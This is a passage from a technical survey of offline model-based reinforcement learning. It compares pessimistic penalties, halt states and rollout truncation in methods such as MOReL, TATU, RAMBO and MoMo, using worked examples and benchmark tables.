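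Ensembles that needed less compute did worse. Training 64 separate networks took about nine times as long as training one. An ensemble with 64 output heads on one shared network trained nearly as fast as a single network, but it failed on AntMaze for most settings.

### Pessimistic value iteration

How large would β have to be for the bound to hold with a known probability? Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, answer this for tasks that last H steps and pay between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. For each state and action it

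1. estimates the reward plus the value of the next state from the data,
2. subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a),
3. raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above the number of remaining steps to that number.

It then chooses the action with the highest result and uses its value in the calculation for the step before.

With probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty has to be at least as large as the estimation error in the first operation for every state, action and step at once. When this holds, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. MOPO's guarantee is similar, but its sum follows the best policy's path in a model rather than in the real environment. Poor data about other actions does no harm, since the penalty keeps the policy from choosing an action just because its estimate happens to be too high.

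In the main case that Jin and colleagues work out, d known features describe each state and action, and rewards and transitions are linear in those features. The simplest example has one feature for each pair of state and action. If the dataset contains a pair n times at a given step, the penalty is then

Γ = β/√(n + 1), with β = c × d × H × √log(2dHK/ξ),

where K is the number of recorded runs and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The factor H is there because a wrong transition can change the value by up to about H. The logarithm pays for making the bound hold everywhere at once. Part of the factor d arises because the algorithm estimates each value from data that it also used for later steps, and splitting the data can reduce it.

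In a small task with 10 pairs, 100 steps, 1,000 recorded runs and ξ = 0.05, β is about 4,180 with c set to 1. Even a pair that appears in every recorded run receives a penalty of 4,180/√1,001, or about 132, although no policy can earn more than 100. The third operation then raises every estimate to zero, so the algorithm cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Reducing the penalty to 1 would take about 28 million runs.

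*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a version for tables of states and actions that drops the factor d. Its penalty is C × H × log(HSA/δ)/√n, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the allowed probability of failure and C is another constant. With C = 1 and the same task, the penalty after 1,000 visits is about 31 at every step, which is still far too large because the reward is at most 1 per step. The penalty falls below 1 only after about 980,000 visits.

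The constants could turn out smaller, and a proof has to cover the worst task that satisfies its assumptions, while most tasks are easier. The theory is more useful for choosing the shape of the penalty, which should shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the amount of data. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the linear case, apart from factors of d and H. In practice, researchers keep a penalty of roughly this shape and tune its size. The multipliers of 4 and 8 in MSG do not come from a theorem, though they apply to an ensemble's standard deviation and so cannot be compared directly with 4,180.

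### How caution at every step adds up

SAC-N and pessimistic value iteration both make a deduction at every step, and bootstrapping carries each deduction back to all the earlier states. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. Suppose also that the networks' predictions at each step have a standard deviation of 0.3 around the right answer. The minimum of ten networks then deducts 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46 at every step, which adds up to 46 after discounting.

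If the errors at different steps are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their discounted total is 0.3/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.1. Applying the same multiplier once to the total would deduct only 1.54 × 2.1, or about 3.

| Networks | Value with a deduction at every step | Value with one deduction from the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 99 |
| 10 | 54 | 97 |
| 500 | 9 | 94 |

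If every option loses the same amount, the policy's choice does not change. The deductions do harm when the alternative is familiar and so loses less. Against a safe option worth 60, the policy with ten networks rejects an option whose true value is 100. With a single deduction from the total, that option still scores well above the safe one.

Here, deducting at every step removes 14 times as much in total as the single deduction, whatever the multiplier. With γ = 0.9 it would remove only 4.4 times as much, so the problem grows with the horizon. If each network were wrong by the same amount in the same direction at every step, no errors would cancel and the two deductions would be equal. Deducting at every step is therefore right for errors that persist but much too cautious for errors that vary. Independent targets help because each network's errors are added up before the spread is measured.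 In this example, even β = 8 applied to the total would leave a value of 83.

### The worst model in a set

Another way to avoid adding up unrelated worst cases is to require that the pessimistic predictions for a plan all come from the same model. Suppose a plan earns 10 at each of two stops. One plausible model predicts 0 at the first stop and 10 at the second, and another predicts the reverse. Adding the lowest prediction at each stop gives the plan a value of 0, which neither model predicts. Taking the lowest total from any single model gives 10.

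*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) searches for such a model during training. In the theoretical version, the policy maximises its return in the worst model from the set of all models that stay close to the fitted one on average over the dataset. The set does not limit what a model predicts where there are no data. If the set contains the real environment, the policy's return in the worst model is a lower bound on its real return.

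Nobody can search the whole set, so RAMBO takes turns. It first improves the policy using short rollouts from the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce

w × (the policy's value in the model) − (log-probability of the recorded transitions).

The first part makes the model less favourable to the policy. For each imagined step, it compares r + γV(s′) with the expected value Q(s,a), then makes better-than-expected outcomes less likely and worse ones more likely. The second part keeps the model's predictions close to the data. It has little effect where there are no data, so the model becomes pessimistic there without any estimate u(s,a).

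RAMBO averaged 68.9 on the twelve walking datasets and 57.9 without its adversarial part, so most of the score did not depend on that part. Rigter and colleagues used w = 0.0003 or w = 0, with rollouts of two or five steps, and some datasets did best at w = 0. MOPO averaged 34.5 in their comparison, but Akgül and colleagues reported 67.6 for the newer implementation, which would make RAMBO's advantage very small.

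Rigter and colleagues picked the best of three settings for each dataset by testing in the real simulator. They also tried a rule that a hospital could use too, which chose the setting from only the size and stability of the Q-values. With this rule, the average fell only to 65.5. On AntMaze, however, RAMBO scored a total of 67 over six tasks, compared with 378 for IQL, which uses no model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies may be too aggressive there and run into walls.

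### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that continues to learn while it acts. It starts with a countable set of possible world-models, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as it observes more. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a fixed share, such as 95 per cent. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those models.

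For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and returns run from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Model 1 (0.6) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

With a share of 85 per cent, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the bold plan, whose worst return under those models is 0.8. With 95 per cent, it also considers model 3 and chooses the careful plan. The share therefore works like β in a confidence bound. It needs to stay below 100 per cent, because otherwise one very unlikely model could determine the choice of plan. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which optimising against the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

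Pessimism can leave good actions untried, so Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It lets the mentor decide if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

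If the mentor would earn 0.8, the careful plan guarantees 0.45 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability (0.8 − 0.45)/2, or 17.5 per cent. Each time it defers, it sees what happens when the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. An offline learner cannot defer to a mentor, so it has to choose a plan using its own pessimistic estimates, however low they are.

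Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event within a chosen class of complexity, a high enough share makes it very likely that the agent is never the first to cause it, even if nobody thought to forbid it. Informally, past observations cannot rule out a model that matches them all but predicts no reward after the event. If the agent's set includes that model, the worst-case value of causing the event is very low.

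The proof requires the true environment to be among the agent's world-models, and running the agent generally takes far too much computation, so no experiment supports the result. The same reasoning applies to beneficial events, so an agent cautious enough never to cause a new kind of accident would also leave the mentor to try any new kind of cure.

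## MOReL: ending the episode when uncertainty is high

MOPO and SAC-N make an uncertain action look worse, but the policy can still take it and collect whatever reward the networks predict afterwards. MOReL removes that later reward. Kidambi and colleagues divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown, and an unknown action sends the imagined robot to the halt state permanently. Earlier algorithms such as R-MAX used a similar division to draw learners that could still explore towards unknown states, whereas MOReL uses it to keep the policy away from them.

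### The detector and the halt state

MOReL first fits a dynamics model to the dataset and builds a detector for unknown actions. It then adds the halt state to the model and trains a policy in the modified model, which Kidambi and colleagues call a pessimistic decision process.

In MOReL's theory, a state-action pair (s,a) is known only if we can guarantee that the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one is at most α. Every other pair is unknown, including pairs for which the model is accurate but nobody can prove it.

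- After a known action, the policy receives r(s,a) and the model draws the next state.
- After an unknown action, the policy receives r(s,a) and the next state is the halt state.

Once halted, the policy receives −κ at every step, for a discounted total of −κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this total is −100, or −99 when discounted back one step, as in the earlier table.

### When halting becomes attractive

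The halt state deters a policy only if continuing is worth more than halting. Suppose a robot is stuck in a ditch. Climbing out takes 50 steps with a reward of −3 each, and the robot then receives a reward of 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the climb contributes −118.5 and the later rewards contribute 60.5, so the plan is worth −58. The robot could instead immediately take an unknown action, which also has a reward of −3 and leads to the halt state.

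| κ | Value of halting | Value of climbing out | Better choice in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −58 | Halt |
| 0.5 | −52.5 | −58 | Halt |
| 1 | −102 | −58 | Climb |
| 3 | −300 | −58 | Climb |

Below κ = 0.56, the policy learns to seek out the unknown action, which is the behaviour that the halt state is meant to prevent. The real world has no halt state, so a robot with this policy would take the action and carry on in a region where it has had no training.

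Setting κ to R_max, the largest absolute reward the task allows, rules this out. Halting is then worth as little as the worst possible future, so no real plan can be worse than halting. Kidambi and colleagues assume this value in their main theorem.

A related method is more exposed to this problem. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each predicted transition an energy, a score that is high when the transition looks implausible. When the energy passes a threshold, they stop the rollout and count the value of the next state as zero. They call this truncation, but a future value of zero makes it a termination with κ = 0. Suppose the model draws ten next states worth −50 each and four of them exceed the threshold. The average value rises from −50 to −30, so the action looks better because some predictions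 are implausible. Fang and colleagues also subtract a penalty for disagreement between their models, which prevents this only if the penalty is large enough.

When the future is worth a lot, a termination with κ = 0 has the opposite effect and strongly deters the policy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a case where an expert can press an emergency stop while a policy is running. The researchers fine-tuned the policy by treating each stop as a termination with no added penalty. The policy still learned to avoid stops, but it abandoned its original behaviour and its success rate collapsed, so the researchers switched to truncation. A designer may not know in advance which of the two effects κ = 0 will have in a given state.

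### The two sides of Theorem 1

Let J be a policy's real return and J_p its return in the pessimistic process. With κ = R_max, and leaving out a term for errors in the distribution of starting states, the theorem gives

J_p ≤ J + 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²

J_p ≥ J − 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)² − 2R_max E[γ^T]/(1 − γ).

T is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment, and is infinite if it never does. The upper limit on J_p protects against exploitation by restricting how far the predicted return can exceed the real one. It has no term for unknown actions, because halting never gives more reward than the real environment would. The lower limit shows how much the process can undervalue a good policy. After the first unknown action, the policy could have received up to R_max/(1 − γ) in the real environment, but the halt state gives it −R_max/(1 − γ).

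With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. If α = 0.01, the model error term is 198. A policy with a predicted return of 100, the maximum, could have a real return of −98, so the guarantee rules out almost none of the possible returns.

Part of this comes from a rounding step in the proof. Kidambi and colleagues run the policy in the model and in the real environment side by side. At each known step, the two runs reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − α. The chance that they have separated by step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, which the proof rounds up to αt. Without this rounding, the error term is 99.5 instead of 198. That is still half the whole range, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step typically goes wrong within about 100 steps, which is also roughly the horizon set by γ = 0.99.

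If the policy first takes an unknown action after 100 steps, the term for unknown actions is 200 × 0.99^100, or about 73. If it first takes one after 10 steps, the term is about 181. The term is an average over runs, so it is 20 for a policy that takes an unknown action immediately in one run out of ten and never in the others.

Together, the two sides limit how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy. The model error counts twice because the value in the pessimistic process may be too high for the learned policy and too low for the best one. If training finds the policy that is optimal in the pessimistic process, the bound on the shortfall is as follows.

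| α | Best policy never takes an unknown action | First after 100 steps | First after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 396 | 469 | 577 |
| 0.0005 | 20 | 93 | 201 |

No shortfall can exceed 200, so only two of the six numbers are informative. Both require a model that is wrong at most once in 2,000 steps and a best policy that stays in the known region for a long time.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid a loss from poor coverage. Their example is a row of states with a reward only at the far end. The dataset contains the right action in the first state and the rewarded action in the last, but nothing useful about the states between them, so a learner can only guess. They say this unavoidable loss matches the loss their guarantee permits up to a logarithmic factor, but at γ = 0.99 it is about 37 times smaller.

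Halting loses nothing in that example, since a model cannot infer the missing actions. But in tasks where the model extrapolates correctly, MOReL gives up reward that a less cautious method could collect.

### From a guarantee to a threshold

Nobody can supply the guarantee that the detector needs, so in practice Kidambi and colleagues use a threshold on the largest disagreement among four networks. They calculate this disagreement for every recorded pair, find its mean and standard deviation over the dataset, and set

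τ = mean + b × standard deviation.

They tune b between 0 and the value at which τ equals the largest disagreement in the dataset. At b = 0, any recorded step with above-average disagreement counts as unknown, while at the maximum b, no recorded step does.

The theoretical detector may mark an accurate prediction as unknown, but it never marks a bad one as known. The practical detector can make either mistake. When it marks a bad prediction as known, the policy keeps all of its imagined reward and the upper limit on J_p no longer holds.

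The theorem also fits the benchmark poorly. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the simulated robots are deterministic, so each action leads to exactly one next state. MOReL's model predicts a normal distribution, which gives any single state a probability of zero. The total variation distance between the two is therefore 1, its maximum, however close the prediction is, and every step would be unknown under the strict definition. A plain distance between predicted and actual states makes more sense here. A bound can use it if the value changes gradually from one state to the next, which is doubtful when the robot is close to falling.

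Lu and colleagues measured how well disagreement detects real errors. They trained policies in a learned model without any safeguard and picked the five that exploited it most, judged by how far their predicted returns exceeded their real ones. They then replayed the imagined steps in the real simulator. On HalfCheetah, disagreement tracked true error less closely on these steps than on recorded steps from datasets the model had not seen. The rank correlations were 0.58 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On Hopper, they were almost the same, at 0.75 and 0.77.

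They also tested disagreement as an alarm for the worst 1 per cent of errors. Disagreement was higher at a randomly chosen bad step than at a randomly chosen other step about 93 per cent of the time. But bad steps are rare, so many alarms were false. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about 26 per cent of the steps above the threshold were among the worst 1 per cent. For the worst 10 per cent of errors, the average was 54 per cent.

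False alarms matter more with a halt rule than with a soft penalty, because each one ends the episode. MOReL plans over rollouts of 400 or 500 steps. If the detector wrongly flags one step in 100, independently each time, fewer than 1 per cent of 500-step rollouts reach the end. If it wrongly flags one step in 1,000, about 61 per cent do.

### The experiments

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on 20 datasets, five for each of four robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant). Each dataset held a million steps. For each robot, one dataset came entirely from a partly trained policy, and the other four mixed in noisy and random actions. The comparison methods had no dynamics model and mostly kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

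MOReL had the highest average return in 12 of the 20 combinations: all five on Ant, all five on Hopper, two on Walker2d and none on HalfCheetah. On the unmixed Hopper dataset it scored 3,642, compared with 2,774 for the best earlier method and about 1,200 for the policy that collected the data. On HalfCheetah it stayed within about 10 per cent of the best earlier method.

MOReL's return depended heavily on the quality of the data. With a dataset of random actions, it fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant. This fits the theorem, since random actions rarely reach the states that a good policy passes through.

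The pattern across robots was similar on D4RL. For each robot, the table averages the scores Kidambi and colleagues list for the four datasets.

| Robot | MOReL | MOPO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 64.3 |
| Walker2d | 65.1 | 28.8 | 53.2 |

MOReL beat MOPO on all eight datasets for the two robots whose episodes end in a fall, and lost on all four for HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early. We would expect this if halting helps with permanent mistakes and a soft penalty helps with recoverable ones. But other differences could also explain the results. Lu and colleagues point out that MOReL's scores come from a newer version of D4RL with better recordings for Hopper. MOReL also trains its policy with a different algorithm from MOPO's, and the gap in average score disappeared when Lu and colleagues tuned the soft penalty more thoroughly.

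Kidambi and colleagues followed common practice in choosing MOReL's settings by running policies in the real simulator, and they tuned b separately for each dataset. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many published offline scores are not directly comparable because they partly reflect how much online tuning each method received. MOReL's tuning included the threshold itself, so its scores measure how well halting works once somebody has found a good τ by trial and error.

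### What the threshold did to exploitation

Planning in the learned model without any safeguard worked fairly well, with returns comparable to some earlier offline methods. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates, which Kidambi and colleagues take as a sign that the policy was exploiting the model. With MOReL, the real return rose almost steadily. The return in the pessimistic process followed it closely and never exceeded it by much.

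They then varied the threshold on Hopper. In this test κ was zero, so the only deterrent was the loss of later rewards.

| Threshold, relative to the largest disagreement in the dataset | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No safeguard | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without a safeguard, the model's estimate of the return was 846 too high. Halting at a threshold of 5 reduced the overestimate to 218, and a threshold of 1 eliminated it. Halting therefore reduced exploitation on this task, but when the threshold was loose, some exploitation remained in the region still classified as known.

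Tightening the threshold further, to 0.1, made the real return 42 per cent lower than at 1, and lower than with no safeguard. The predicted return was lower still, because the real robot keeps walking past the point where the model ends the episode. Some of the loss may come from the training process rather than from an overly cautious policy. Kidambi and colleagues observe that when episodes often end abruptly, slight changes in the policy cause large swings in the return, so learning becomes slow and noisy.

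Kidambi and colleagues found that any penalty κ of zero or more gave similar results on these robots, whose rewards are mostly positive for moving forward. They add that this may not hold elsewhere, and it clearly does not in the ditch example. The table covers only one robot and gives no figures for the variation between training runs.

### The paper and the released code

When Lu and colleagues examined the code that Kidambi and colleagues had released, they found several differences from the paper:

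- The code has no absorbing halt state.
- The penalty for halting appears to be significantly different.
- The code calculates and tunes the threshold in another way.
- It sets a minimum rollout length of four steps, which the paper does not mention.
- The policy network has 64 units in each layer instead of 32.

They also object that the code uses a built-in reward formula instead of a learned reward, although the paper states that it treats the reward as known.

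The missing halt state need not matter, because ending the rollout with a single penalty of γκ/(1 − γ) gives an unknown action exactly the same value as an endless series of small penalties. The paper's appendix describes something like this, in which the rollout stops and receives one large negative reward. For Hopper, that reward is 50 below the lowest in the dataset. If the lowest reward is close to zero, a single penalty of 50 is equivalent to a halt state with κ of about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The theorem requires κ = R_max, which must be at least 3.6 because the policy has a return of 3,642 in at most 1,000 steps. The penalty is therefore about a seventh of what the theorem requires, even before accounting for any difference between the paper and the code.

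Applying the penalty only once also brings back the risk that the policy will learn to halt deliberately. In a task with a reward of −1 at every step, the same rule would set the penalty at 51. The policy would learn to halt, because halting would give a return of −51 and continuing forever would give −100. In a true halt state, where the penalty of 51 applies at every step, the return would be −5,100.

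The four-step minimum is harder to judge. If it keeps a rollout going for four steps even when the detector flags an action as unknown, the policy can collect imagined reward from unknown actions near the start. Four steps are a small part of MOReL's long rollouts, but they would be most of a MOPO rollout.

Lu and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether MOReL did better than MOPO because of its pessimistic process or in spite of it, since a better training algorithm or dynamics model could also explain the difference. An experiment to settle this would keep the networks, training algorithm, data and rollout length the same and change only what happens at the threshold. One version would halt, another would subtract a penalty and continue, and a third would stop the rollout but estimate its future value. Neither group ran this experiment. The Hopper test shows that termination can reduce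 exploitation compared with no safeguard, but not that it works better than a soft penalty of suitable strength.

Lu and colleagues offer one argument against stopping early. They found that the model's errors within a single imagined rollout tended to appear as short spikes, after which the predictions often became accurate again. They suggest penalising the bad steps without ending the rollout, and leave the design of such a method to future work.

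The way they measured these errors weakens the argument. At each step they loaded the imagined state into the real simulator and checked only the next prediction. If the model wrongly predicts a safe landing, as in the MOPO example, the error spikes once. Later predictions start from a state where the robot is still upright, and they can be accurate for that state. A short spike can therefore come from a permanent mistake, and a single penalty may be too small for it.

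## TATU and other methods that cut imagined rollouts short

MOReL stops the rollout at an unknown action and then gives the policy a fixed reward at every later step. A less drastic option is to stop simulating and train on the steps imagined so far. TATU (trajectory truncation with uncertainty) does this, and Zhang and colleagues designed it to be added to existing algorithms.

TATU starts from a recorded state and runs the model forward for at most five steps in the main experiments. At each step it

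1. chooses an action and draws the next state from one of five networks,
2. subtracts λu(s,a) from the reward, with MOPO's measure of u and λ = 1,
3. adds u(s,a) to a running total for the rollout,
4. stores the step as training data if the total is at most ε, and otherwise stops.

To set ε, Zhang and colleagues calculate u for every recorded step and divide the largest value by a constant, usually 2 but 3.5 for three of the Hopper datasets. With a divisor of 2, a whole rollout may accumulate only half as much uncertainty as the most uncertain recorded step. The threshold adjusts to the scale of u, which varies between datasets, but it also depends on one extreme step. If one recorded step is ten times as uncertain as any other, ε is ten times what it would be without that step.

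### A limit on each step or on the total

MOReL compares each step's uncertainty with τ, while TATU compares the running total with ε. The two methods can therefore cut an imagined rollout at different points, whether its uncertainty is steady or has a single spike.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rollout, u | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Running total | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
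| Spiky rollout, u | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Running total | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A per-step limit of τ = 0.5 lets the steady rollout finish and stops the spiky one at step 3. A limit of ε = 1.1 on the total stops the steady rollout at step 4 and lets the spiky one finish. The per-step limit is better at catching one large mistake, such as a wrongly predicted landing, while the limit on the total is better at catching small errors that build up.

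Limiting the total uncertainty also stops rollouts that stay just below the per-step threshold. A policy that keeps u at 0.49 can continue forever under a threshold of τ = 0.5, but its total exceeds a limit of ε = 1.1 at the third step. Neither rule helps in a blind spot, where the model is wrong but u is close to zero.

If τ and ε were equal, a limit on the total would always stop a rollout at the same step as a limit on each step, or earlier, because u is never negative. A limit on the total is also, in effect, a limit on length. If a typical step has a tenth of the largest recorded uncertainty and the divisor is 2, the rollout stops after about five steps, even if every step is as familiar as the data. MOReL's long rollouts would need a far larger ε. Ni and colleagues, who want long rollouts, use a limit on each step and no fixed maximum length.

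### What the theorem guarantees

In the theory, u is again the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the real distribution. Apart from discounting, ε then caps the chance that the imagined run has separated from the real one before the cut. Let r̄ be the largest absolute reward after all penalties, including an extra penalty κ at the cut. Leaving out errors in the starting states, Zhang and colleagues state that

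- the predicted return is at most r̄ε above the real return,
- the predicted return is at most r̄ε + r̄/(1 − γ) below it.

The TATU paper calls its guarantee tighter than MOReL's, in which the damage from model errors can grow with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ)². TATU caps the total error, so the damage grows only with 1/(1 − γ).

With rewards of at most 1, λ = κ = 1 and u at most 1, r̄ is 3. If ε = 0.05, the predicted return can be at most 0.15 too high, compared with 198 under MOReL's theorem at α = 0.01. But at γ = 0.99 it can be 300 too low, even though real returns span only 200. More data does not reduce this 300, because it comes from the term r̄/(1 − γ), which remains even when the model is perfect. MOReL's bound on the loss, by contrast, shrinks to zero if the model is perfect and the best policy never takes an unknown action.

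The limit of 0.15 also holds only if stopping early doesn't raise the return, a condition the proof overlooks. As in the ditch example, this condition fails in a task with a reward of −1 at every step. The real return is −100, but a rollout that stops after five steps with a penalty of 1 returns about −6, so the prediction is 94 too high.

### The value at the cut

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 per step and the rollout stops after five steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of the five rewards is 4.9, and the return from later steps is multiplied by 0.99⁵, or 0.951.

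| What the learner assumes after the fifth step | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9 |
| A single penalty of 1 at the cut, then nothing | 3.9 |
| A halt state with −1 per step for ever | −90.2 |
| A future worth 100, which is correct | 100 |
| A future worth 150, which is too high | 147.5 |

The imagined steps are identical in all five cases. The policy would reject this rollout in favor of a safe alternative worth 60 if the future counts as zero or carries a penalty, and would accept it if Q estimates the future. Rejecting the rollout loses 40 if the robot can really carry on, while accepting it loses 55 if the robot is about to fall.

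Towers and colleagues would call the first three rows terminations and the last two truncations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that treated each time limit as a real ending, and so wrongly set the value of future rewards to zero. In a grid world with two goals, it did not learn the policy that is best without a limit.

It is not obvious which row applies to TATU. Zhang and colleagues describe the cut as an ending with a penalty κ, which corresponds to 3.9. But their listed algorithm discards both the step that takes the total past ε and that step's penalty. The last stored step then gets its future value from Q, so the start is worth 100 or 147.5, depending on whether Q is right.

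After a short rollout, nearly all of the value comes from the Q network's estimate at the final state. An error of 50 in that estimate adds 47.5 to the value five steps earlier and 18 to the value a hundred steps earlier. Cutting the rollout short limits how far the policy can exploit the model, but it gives more weight to a Q network that may never have been trained on that final state.

### TATU's results

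Zhang and colleagues first added TATU to MOPO and to COMBO, which learns low values for imagined steps without estimating uncertainty. The table shows their scores for each robot, averaged over four D4RL datasets.

| Robot | MOPO | MOPO with TATU | COMBO | COMBO with TATU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.1 | 59.1 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| Hopper | 37.1 | 86.8 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| Walker2d | 49.1 | 67.9 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
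| All | 49.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 72.0 |

TATU also made MOPO much more consistent. On Hopper medium, the standard deviation between training runs fell from 34.9 to 1.3.

TATU's large gain over MOPO depends on a weak baseline, which Zhang and colleagues obtained by retraining MOPO with its original code. Fang and colleagues list an average score of 70.3 for MOPO without an uncertainty threshold, close to the 71.3 it reached with TATU. On Hopper medium-replay, TATU raised MOPO's score from 32.7 to 104.4, but Fang and colleagues list 103.5 for MOPO alone. TATU may still have some advantage on Hopper medium, where MOPO scored 104.3 with it, compared with 62.8 for MOPO alone in Fang and colleagues' table.

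Zhang and colleagues also used TATU to produce extra data for three methods that have no dynamics model. A separate network that imitates the recorded actions chose the actions in the imagined rollouts, so the policy in training could not steer them towards the model's errors. Over 15 datasets, the average score rose from 67.3 to 73.3 for CQL, from 67.5 to 72.9 for TD3+BC (which maximises Q while imitating its data) and from 64.5 to 69.0 for BCQ (which restricts the policy to actions like the recorded ones). The comparison did not include uncut rollouts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from cutting rollouts short and how much came from the extra data.

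They then varied the divisor on Hopper medium-replay. A larger divisor means a smaller ε and earlier cuts.

| Divisor | MOPO with TATU | TD3+BC with TATU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.4 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 104.4 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 98.7 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 96.4 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 58.6 |

MOPO takes 95 per cent of its training steps from rollouts, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its decline to the small amount of imagined data that passes a strict threshold. TD3+BC is partly trained to imitate its data, so a bad imagined step does more damage. It scored 60.9 on this dataset with no imagined data, and did better at only one of the five thresholds. The best threshold depends on the algorithm as well as on the model's errors. TD3+BC with TATU scored 65.7 in the main comparison, presumably because that used a different mix of real and imagined data.

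The maximum rollout length made little difference to MOPO with TATU between 3 and 10 steps. It scored between 100 and 105 with limits of 3, 5, 7 and 10 steps, but only 26.7 with one-step rollouts.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rollouts with and without a cut more directly, although not in a fully offline setting. The method tries to make a policy trained with MBPO more robust by shifting the model's predictions towards next states with low values. These shifts also push the model outside its training data, so the method stops a rollout when the ensemble's variance passes a threshold. Without the cut, the resulting policy performed worse than the original, so planning for bad outcomes did not protect it when the model predicting them was unreliable.

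### Leaving the cut step out of the value updates

*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) replaces the ensemble with a Morse network. This network gives each state-action pair a certainty M(s,a) between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for recorded pairs and falls as a pair becomes less like them. The paper's method, MoMo, multiplies the certainties along a rollout and stops when the product drops below 0.95 for walking robots or 0.98 for a robot hand. If every step has a certainty of 0.99, the product is 0.951 after five steps and 0.941 after six, so a walking rollout stops at the sixth. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule is equivalent to limiting the total uncertainty along the rollout, with −log M as the uncertainty of each step.

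When MoMo cuts a rollout short, it leaves the step that crosses the threshold out of the value updates, rather than treating the cut as an ending or bootstrapping from it. The update for the previous step still uses the value of the state where the rollout stopped, and MoMo adds log M(s′,a′) to that value as a soft penalty. When the certainty M is 0.5, this subtracts 0.69. The policy also maximises Q plus log M, which keeps its actions close to the recorded ones.

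| Version | Average over 12 walking datasets |
|---|---|
| MoMo | 80.9 |
| Without rollouts | 73.1 |
| With rollouts, without the penalty on next values | 70.7 |

Without the penalty, adding rollouts that were cut short gave a lower average score than using no rollouts. On the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, lowering the threshold from 0.95 towards 0.80 reduced the scores, which Srinivasan and Knottenbelt attribute to overestimated values spreading through Q. Raising it to 0.98 changed little. They used the same settings for all the walking tasks, so their scores depend less on tuning in the simulator than those of methods that are tuned separately for each dataset.

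A weakness is that the Morse network's training includes no unfamiliar states. It learns by comparing recorded actions with random actions in the same recorded states. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt acknowledge that the network extrapolates poorly and cut rollouts short to keep them near the data, but they rely on the same network to detect when a rollout has gone too far.

### A soft penalty inside the boundary and a maximal one outside

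Fang and colleagues call their method MC-ETM (manifold-constrained energy-based transition models). Training lowers the energy of recorded transitions and raises the energy of false ones, many of which closely resemble real ones. To predict a next state, the model starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy. If the final energy is above a threshold δ, the model has found no plausible next state and the rollout stops. The test applies to each step separately, as in MOReL.

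Their theory combines two penalties. Inside the trusted region, it subtracts a multiple of the disagreement between the ensemble's predicted values, much as MOBILE does. Outside it, where disagreement may no longer reflect the error, it subtracts the largest possible return, R_max/(1 − γ). The learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most

2 × (expected discounted penalties on the best policy's path inside the region) + 2R_max/(1 − γ) × (probability that this path ever leaves the region).

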